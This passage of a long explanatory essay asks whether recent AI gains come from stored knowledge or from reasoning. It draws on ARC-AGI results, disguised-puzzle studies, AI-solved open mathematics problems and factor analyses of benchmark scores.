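The colour code proves that the model's training data included the format, but not that practice raised its score. Chollet published the first tasks in 2019, so any large collection of web text would probably include the code. The foundation describes how deliberate practice could work. A model writes new puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and its developers then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model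 would have little left to work out during the test. The process would supply semantic duplicates of the test puzzles. The foundation thinks something like this happened "either incidentally or intentionally", but it has not measured the effect.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues concluded more broadly that current models' reasoning is tied to what the models know, while human reasoning is not. They say a model reasons reliably only in fields that its pretraining covered and where its answers could be checked automatically during training. By contrast, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, calls breadth of knowledge and fluid reasoning "orthogonal challenges".

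ARC-AGI-3 was designed partly to reduce the effect of practice on scores. Only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and deliberately different. Scores on such games rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, which is some evidence against the view that models can reason only about familiar kinds of problems. That evidence would be weaker if developers had trained their models on many invented games of the same type. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't see what commercial models are trained on.

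### Computation and software

More computation per question raises scores on the static puzzles. The early o3 went from 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 when it used 172 times as much computation. A company called Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a program that has the model repeatedly criticize and revise its answers. This raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost per task. Still, extra computation helps only if the model can use it. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

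The games show a different pattern. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists results at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
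| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard setup, more thinking per move raised the score and lowered the total cost, because the model finished in fewer moves. With the adapter, extra thinking made almost no difference. Without the adapter, the model had apparently needed it mostly to work out again what it had understood a move earlier.

OpenAI had come across this problem with the previous model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

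The Decoder, a technology news site, compared that 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison probably unfairly favors OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because its score comes from the public games, which are easier, while Opus 5's appears to come from the private ones.

None of these changes gave the models a fact or a hint about any game, so the scores without the changes understated what the models could work out. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, every customer could use them, and testers reported the settings and the cost.

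A program that researchers at Duke University wrote for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without it. The researchers had seen a few of the public games while building the program. Their strategy evidently suited some games and not others, and it supplied part of the reasoning in the successful case.

The foundation's open competition mixes all these ingredients. The best ARC-AGI-2 score there rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an openly available model with 176 billion parameters. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 with four modest graphics processors and twelve hours. For the games, the system tests guesses in short bursts of moves and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable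 scripts to files. It scored 75.56 on them. Frieder credits the results to a combination of many design and training choices, so they can't be attributed to the model or the software alone.

Better reasoning remains the most plausible explanation for much of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A model working out answers it had not stored would be expected to behave this way, though it could have learned a method for exploring games in training. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and says the key question is how robust the ability is.

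### Disguised languages and invented rules

Researchers can also disguise an ordinary problem so that a model can't use what it might already know about it, as Kambhampati's group did with Mystery Blocksworld. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Korgul and colleagues, 2025) does this with problems from linguistics olympiads. The solver sees some sentences in a little-known language with their translations, infers the grammar and translates new sentences. A model that already knows something of the language can skip part of the inference. The team therefore changed the spelling by consistent rules that preserved the grammatical patterns but left words that matched no language on record.

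The best model's score fell from about 0.6 on the original problems to 0.48 without the familiar words, so it kept about four fifths of its score. Knowledge of the languages probably accounts for less than the full drop, because strange spellings also break up into unusual tokens and may be harder for a model to read.

Each question in *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead states an invented rule, such as a made-up arithmetic operation or cipher, which the model has to apply. In some questions the premises contradict common knowledge, and a model that answers from memory gets them wrong. GPT-4o scored 58.0% and o1-preview 72.9%. Both models were given the rules, so stored facts explain little of the 15-point difference. The difference is good evidence that the early reasoning models were better at following a procedure, but weaker evidence that they were better at discovering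 one, which is the hard part of ARC-AGI.

Both results predate the strongest models of 2026. *LINGOLY-TOO* shows how much one model's score depended on familiar material, whereas *KOR-Bench* shows that scores rose from one model to another on tasks without such material.

### Apple's collapsing puzzles

The best-known negative result of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), from Apple. The team used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

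Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

In "The Illusion of Thinking," Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The paper suggests that the model had seen few worked examples of larger river-crossing puzzles because they are rare online.

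In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. The team had counted these cases as failures. He also argued that the longest lists of moves exceeded the models' output limits, and that models could write a short program to print the moves. Writing that program is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because many programming textbooks include it.

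*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, July 2025) retested models on two of the puzzles. On solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, which undermines the idea that they had only memorized small cases. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around 8 disks even when giving only a few moves at a time, so output limits do not fully explain the difficulty.

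In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for each move separately and chose each one by a vote among several answers. The result suggests that the obstacle in this puzzle was the build-up of small mistakes rather than the lack of a method. Later models have also solved long-open problems in mathematics, so it is hard to argue that there is a general ceiling on the complexity models can handle.

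### Easy questions that must all be right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, also tests for small mistakes. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

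The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of questions counted only if the model got every variant right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest by this measure, with 92.4%, according to Faisal's report *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

Much of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. The top models score only slightly below that, so their errors seem to be mostly occasional slips, with little sign that they know one version of a question but don't understand its variants. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy ones, because the team kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

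Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Most of the errors are therefore not explained by missing facts or weak reasoning. A model can fail a puzzle that needs no stored knowledge because it misread the picture, so a newer model can score higher just by reading pictures more accurately.

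## Open problems whose answers nobody had written down

Unsolved research problems may need a great deal of stored knowledge, whereas ARC puzzles need almost none. A model cannot have stored the answer to an unsolved problem, because nobody had written it down, but the training data may have included everything needed for it, including the definitions, the partial results and methods from neighbouring fields. A model's solution may therefore consist largely of stored knowledge.

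The test works only if people can recognize a correct answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems whose solutions a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Nobody knew of such a table when Epoch AI set the problem, but a computer could check all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. For proofs, mathematicians use Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before and reject text that only resembles a proof.

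A problem is called open when experts know of no solution, but one could still exist in an overlooked paper or in someone's unpublished notes.

### How many problems AI has solved

Developers can also try many problems and announce only their successes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's listed prices. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

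Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, for its next release, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and on 6 October published papers on 372 of them, or 9%. It listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The many failures matter less here than they would on a multiple-choice test, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing but can't guess its way through a long proof.

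*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong user djbinder (2026), gives the broadest count. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the pace of the previous record, which was four in one year.

Ranking open problems by how often they are mentioned keeps AI companies from choosing the ones that make their models look good. But mentions measure attention more than difficulty, and a model can draw on a large literature about a much-discussed problem. People solved some of the problems with heavy help from AI, so the count of solved problems reflects what people and models achieved together.

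Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar share for OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372. One would expect more counterexamples if models were mainly good at search, because a single exception disproves a general claim and a fast program can sometimes find one with little insight. Most of the results are general proofs, but a general proof can still be a routine combination of known methods, so one has to read the proofs to find out how much was new.

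### Old and new parts of the spanning tree algorithm

One well-documented case comes from Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns with cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns. Computer scientists call the towns vertices, the links edges and the costs weights.

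The open question was whether a deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices, could always find this tree in time proportional to the number of edges. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a randomized algorithm already ran that fast, and the best deterministic one was slower only by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any graph that could physically exist. That gap had remained for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years working on it.

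Much of the solution was already known. An algorithm can always discard the heaviest edge on any closed loop, since the rest of the loop still connects that edge's ends. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had also shown that it is enough to bound the number of times an algorithm compares two weights, because their method turns that bound into a bound on running time.

The new part is Find and Project, a procedure that identifies unnecessary edges with few comparisons. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) credits it to Khanna, Putterman and Song and describes an adapted version. Each vertex lists some of its neighbours, and the algorithm picks a small set of vertices, called portals, so that every full list contains at least one portal. It then moves edges into a smaller graph of only the portals and repeats this there.

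For example, suppose a link between towns A and B costs 7, a link from A to portal P costs 4, and a link from B to portal Q costs 5. In the smaller graph, the link between A and B becomes a link between P and Q that still costs 7. If the algorithm has already connected P and Q there through links that cost at most 6, the original graph must have a route from A to B with no link above 6. The link between A and B is then the most expensive on a loop, so the algorithm can discard it.

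The method fails when a link to a portal has a greater weight than the edge being tested. Much of the proof therefore shows that this happens for only a few edges.

The choice of portals also relies on an old idea. In Bosagh Zadeh's version, a random choice would be good enough on average, so at least one good choice must exist. The algorithm finds it by trying every possibility. This would normally be far too slow, but the search compares no weights, so it can be ignored under Pettie and Ramachandran's result.

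The goal, the rule for discarding edges and the method for avoiding randomness were all in the literature. The new contribution was a way to combine them, with a proof that the combination works. Khanna, Putterman and Song write that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used GPT-6.2 Astra, then verified and simplified its work. By the end of November, one researcher had already built on the idea to show that 944 comparisons per edge are enough, and Bosagh Zadeh had reduced that to 5.824.

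### Known methods in unexpected places

OpenAI's result on colouring the plane has a similar mix of old and new. The question is how many colours the plane needs so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with an arrangement of 1,581 points, which others later reduced to 509.

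Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected OpenAI to have found a bigger arrangement that rules out five colours. The model instead used measurable colourings, which are roughly those in which each colour covers a region with a well-defined area. Kenneth Falconer had shown decades earlier that these need at least five colours, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new. The model proved that any valid colouring with five colours could be turned into one that is measurable in a weaker sense, and then that no such colouring exists. Lean has checked the proof.

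Other mathematicians recognized their own methods in the October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart".

The release also included a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers is zero. The model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they could lie. Leech and colleagues report that the stated contribution of the 199-page paper is making two existing methods compatible.

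Some of the new parts look much less familiar. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, calling the model's central construction "a completely new bizarre code". She also complained that the paper was almost unreadable without help from AI and that its citations were often irrelevant. The fact that an expert didn't recognize the construction is good evidence that it wasn't a standard one, though she gave this reaction on the first evening.

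In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The conjecture is that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, has no short formula of additions and multiplications, even if intermediate results can be reused. The closely related determinant has one. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs compress something and then apply diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that targeted a direct consequence of the result. A model that mostly repeated what it had read would probably have followed that programme. But since two companies' models found similar proofs, the route may not have been far from what both had read.

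### An attack on the HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers review a new scheme by trying to break it, so an attack they miss is also an answer nobody had written down. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had withstood two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

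The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to look for a mistake in the attack, withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

If two years of review had produced no attack on HAWK like the model's, the model could not have recalled a published one, though it could have recalled a technique that had worked on other schemes. How much the person contributed is harder to judge. Willison quotes one prompt from Anthropic's work, telling the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". That prompt sets a standard without suggesting a method, but it is little evidence about 60 hours of work.

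### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

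The idea could have reached the model if Anthropic had trained Claude on those conversations. The company denied this in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) and added that its biology team cannot read users' conversations. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Claude may also have found the system independently, since two groups that search similar databases for similar patterns can make the same discovery.

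Public statements don't settle which of these happened. The full prompts and dated records of the search would help a great deal, because they would show who first suggested looking there.

A hint also matters more in a database search than in a proof. Most of the difficulty in a search may be knowing what to look for, so a single sentence from a person could contain most of the discovery. A model that is told to try measurable colourings still has to construct a long argument. Even so, people may have contributed more to the mathematical results than the papers show. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs.

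### How far recall can explain a proof

Wide recall probably explains part of the models' success. A mathematician knows a few fields well, while a model is trained on text from nearly all of them. If many open problems needed only a combination of two known ideas from specialists who had never met, a model with wide recall would be well placed to solve them. Sauer's trick and the two reconciled methods in the Riemann paper fit this account. If this account is right, some of the 2026 results came from a stock of easy combinations that will run out.

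But a model can know every technique a proof needs and still be far from having the proof. Ten thousand known techniques would form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are useless for any given problem, and a useful one still has to be adapted, often over dozens of pages in which a single error ruins the result. Someone who shares Kambhampati's view could answer that the model recalls plausible steps and a checker rejects the bad ones. That could work for short proofs, but in long ones the number of possible paths grows so quickly that the model must already be good at choosing among them.

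Timing gives another reason to doubt that recall is enough. In mid-2025, the leading models' best-known achievement in mathematics was a gold medal at an olympiad for school students. By late 2026, models were solving famous research problems, although the published literature had grown only slightly. New publications can't account for that change, but the newer models may have retained more of the existing papers, and practice during RL may have taught them better methods of proof. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the improvement came from something other than new facts, but it can't separate reasoning from procedural knowledge.

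### Models trained only on old text

A stricter test would use a model trained only on text written before the problem was solved. For example, developers could train a model on text from before 1905 and ask it to explain the experimental puzzles that led Einstein to special relativity that year. Anyone could grade the response because the answer is now known, and the model could draw only on what physicists knew at the time.

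Researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne have trained models of this kind, called Ranke-4B, on text with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. They built the models to study how people of those periods wrote and thought, not to test discovery. The models have 4 billion parameters, and the supply of old text limits how much larger such a model could usefully be. If one failed to discover relativity, the reason might be that it is too weak.

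A success would need careful checking too. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions, and a few misdated pages could reveal the answer. The wording of the question could also reveal it. For example, asking whether time might pass differently for a moving observer already supplies the hardest part of the idea.

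## Scoring models on separate scales for knowledge and reasoning

Researchers can also use statistics to separate the abilities after testing, without changing the questions. They give many models many questions and study which models get which questions right. If some models do well on trivia and others on logic puzzles, the two kinds of question probably draw on different abilities.

### Why one number fits so well

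Factor analysis uses the correlations between test scores to identify a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce those correlations. Suppose four models score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a trivia test and 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a logic test. The correlation between the tests is 1, so one factor accounts for all eight scores. Adding a second would not improve the fit, even if trivia and logic draw on completely different abilities.

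Models' knowledge and reasoning scores usually rise together because developers tend to improve everything at once. A new model usually has more parameters, more training text and better post-training than the last one. Psychologists could separate crystallized from fluid intelligence because the two don't always vary together in people. Older adults, for example, usually keep their vocabulary while getting worse at unfamiliar puzzles.

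Item response models analyze answers to individual questions instead of total scores. In a common version, an AI model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is one half, and its discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises around b. A model whose ability is one unit above b succeeds 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. Software then finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the right and wrong answers. Epoch AI's capabilities index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. The index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

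A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. It usually adds up the effects of the abilities, so strong reasoning can make up for missing knowledge. That is realistic for a multiple-choice question where a model can rule out the wrong options, but not for a question that only tests recall of a fact.

*metabench* analyzed the scores of more than 5,000 language models on six benchmarks with 28,632 questions in total, including GSM8k and MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. It found one common factor, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score. Less than 3% of the questions were enough to reconstruct the total score with a typical error of 0.58 percentage points. The project set out to measure both reasoning and knowledge, but a single factor can't separate them. The two rose and fell together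 among these models, though they may still be different abilities.

### BenchMIRT and the test of hazardous knowledge

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies a multidimensional item response model to 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, and it produced two main factors, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The table shows how closely some benchmarks follow the general reasoning factor.

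| Benchmark | Main content | Correlation with "general reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 0.97 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 0.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.81 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 |
| MuSR | Mysteries and similar puzzles | 0.67 |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge, with ignorance scored as good | −0.89 |

The name "general reasoning" is Ai2's interpretation of the factor. The benchmark closest to the factor is MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of academic knowledge. Among the reasoning tests, the furthest from it is MuSR, whose mysteries require little such knowledge. "General knowledge" or "overall capability" would fit the table about as well.

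WMDP makes the problem clearer. It asks about facts that could help someone misuse a biological agent, make a chemical weapon or break into a computer. Ai2 counts a failure to give the dangerous answer as the desired result, so the correlation of −0.89 means that models that score higher on general reasoning also tend to know more hazardous facts. The factor accounts for about 79% of the variance in models' scores on this test, though that figure is probably somewhat inflated because the WMDP answers also helped to determine the factor.

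Better reasoning could raise WMDP scores by helping a model eliminate wrong options. Larger models may also score higher because they have stored more knowledge of every kind, including biology and chemistry. Ai2's correlation fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that a model could use reasoning to work out hazardous knowledge it never stored.

The method did separate safety from the rest, probably because developers differ in how strictly they train models to refuse harmful requests, and a strong model can be either strict or permissive. It could also separate knowledge from reasoning if enough models were strong in one and weak in the other.

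The main objection to the statistical route is that the factors depend on the models and tests in the sample. Suppose two small models with extra training in reasoning join the four in the earlier example. They score 30 and 40 on trivia but 50 and 60 on logic. The original four models have not changed, but the correlation between the tests falls from 1 to 0.33, and an analysis with several tests of each kind would now find two factors.

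Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce other factors and that all the models it analyzed came out by March 2025. It repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two factors each time. The factors are therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the fitting procedure, but this is little evidence that they would hold for newer models or different tests.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

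Researchers can avoid that dependence by deciding in advance which abilities to measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's division and a century of factor analysis of human test results. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

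| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

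General knowledge accounts for 1 of the 30 points gained, or 3% of the rise, and on-the-spot reasoning for 7 points, or 23%. Counting memory retrieval as knowledge adds nothing to knowledge's share, because both models scored 4 on it. Most of the rise comes from other abilities, with vision and hearing together making up a third of the total rise. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sorts the ten abilities into fluid and crystallized intelligence but assigns vision and hearing to neither group.

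Mathematics could count as either knowledge or reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues write that advanced problems require both mathematical ability and reasoning, but they also list mathematics among the abilities that benefit from vast training data. If its 6 points count as reasoning, reasoning's share rises to 43%. If mathematics, reading and writing all count as acquired knowledge, knowledge's share rises from 3% to 37%.

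The small rise in the knowledge score also reflects how easy the test is. A model gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school, and further subjects add no points. GPT-4 already had 8 of the 10 points, so even a model that had stored far more facts could have gained only 2.

GPT-5 gained its single point in culture, which covers current affairs and popular culture. Models can use a search engine for current affairs, and the popular culture questions include pictures and music. The gain may therefore have come from search or from image or audio processing, rather than from new facts in the model's parameters.

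Strict pass marks have the opposite effect on reasoning. To earn the point for planning, a model must solve at least 90% of the problems on two tests, including ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 35% of such problems in the experiment by Kambhampati's group, which would earn it nothing. It could therefore have some reasoning ability and still score 0 for reasoning, and some of the 7-point rise may come from partial abilities that improved enough to pass.

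The reasoning score covers a good range of tasks, including deduction, planning, working out what other people believe, and finding the rule behind a pattern. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that researchers often use a single pattern puzzle to stand for all reasoning, although psychologists distinguish deductive, quantitative and inductive kinds.

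The equal weights matter as much as the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI systems. Reasoning tests predict how well people do at other mental tasks, but they may not do the same for models. The next table shows how other weights would divide the same rise in score.

| Weights | Knowledge | Reasoning | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
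| 10% for each ability | 3% | 23% | 73% |
| 40% for knowledge, the rest shared equally | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| 40% for reasoning, the rest shared equally | 2% | 65% | 34% |

The share of reasoning ranges from 20% to 65%, even though the results for each ability stay the same. The share of knowledge stays low throughout because GPT-4's knowledge score was already so close to the maximum. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that psychological theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves open the choice of weights and the rule for combining them.

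*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) changed the rule for combining the ten scores, because an ordinary average lets a strength offset a complete failure elsewhere. Fourati averaged the results over a range of stricter rules, including the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-4's total fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% (his slightly higher starting figure) to 24%.

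Under such rules, most of the gain in the total comes from abilities that start near zero. Raising knowledge from 80% to 90% increases a geometric mean of ten scores by only 1.2%, whatever the other nine are. Raising reasoning from 0 to 70% makes a total of zero positive, provided no other score is zero. Because GPT-5 still scores 0 on long-term memory storage, Fourati had to replace zeros with a tiny positive number, and the size of that number affects the result.

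In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests, using published results such as ARC-AGI-3 scores, and notes that nobody has tested the model directly on some of the proposed dimensions. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a model will reach at least 95 points by the end of 2028.

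Scores for the 2026 models would be little help in separating gains in knowledge from gains in reasoning. GPT-5 scored 43 points below the maximum, but only 1 of those points is for knowledge, 3 are for reasoning and none are for mathematics. Most of the rest are for memory, vision, hearing and speed. Even a model that proves famous conjectures could therefore score at most 3 points higher than GPT-5 for reasoning.

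### Rating the questions

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated what 16,108 questions require before looking at how the models did. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the team rated each on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Five scales cover knowledge of areas such as natural science or everyday life, and eleven cover other abilities, including logical and quantitative reasoning. The remaining two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. The team calls the rated collection ADeLe.

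For example, in a classic psychology question, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the task is to predict where Sally will look for it. This question could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model might be at level 4 in natural science but level 2 in logic. If it fails a question that requires level 2 in science and level 4 in logic, weak logic is the likely cause.

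GPT-4o assigned the ratings using written instructions with examples for every level. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the levels the people agreed on.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the team kept only questions whose demand for natural science was at least as high as every other demand. They grouped these by level and fitted a curve to the model's success rate. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it would get half the questions right. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3 on this scale, based on 3,785 questions.

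Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models in this way, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Ability on the knowledge scales mostly increased with model size. Models that write out their reasoning did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, forming abstractions, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning they were trained on its written reasoning, had much of the same advantage. But spatial reasoning seemed to need both size and written reasoning.

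The overall scores show how far reasoning training can compensate for size. The table gives the percentage of all ADeLe questions that each model answered correctly.

| Llama model, parameters | Correct | Distilled R1 model, parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.6% | 1.5 billion | 35.3% |
| 3 billion | 37.8% | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 11 billion | 46.3% | 14 billion | 69.8% |
| 90 billion | 64.5% | 32 billion | 74.8% |
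| 405 billion | 68.3% | – | – |

The distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored slightly higher than a Llama model 29 times its size. Since small and distilled models had lower knowledge scores, better reasoning probably explains much of its success. But the two families also differ in their pretraining data. The distilled models are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which completed MATH-500 problems from memory in the experiments on random rewards. A cleaner comparison would use two versions of the same base model, only one of which had received reasoning training.

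ADeLe is also the best reply to the objection about samples. Zhou and colleagues point out that two factor analyses of language models, only months apart, found different factors. A model's ability on an ADeLe scale depends only on its own answers and the ratings of the questions, so adding new models would leave it unchanged, and adding much harder questions should change it little. Knowledge and reasoning can rise together in every model and still be separable, because some questions require much of one and little of the other.

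The ratings also help to predict results. A simple program used a question's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing its answer to estimate whether a given model would answer correctly. When comparing a random question that the model got right with a random one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time. This fell to 75% on benchmarks that the program had not seen, with the largest drops for the reasoning models. The scales clearly capture something relevant to success, but good predictions don't prove that the scales separate knowledge from reasoning correctly.

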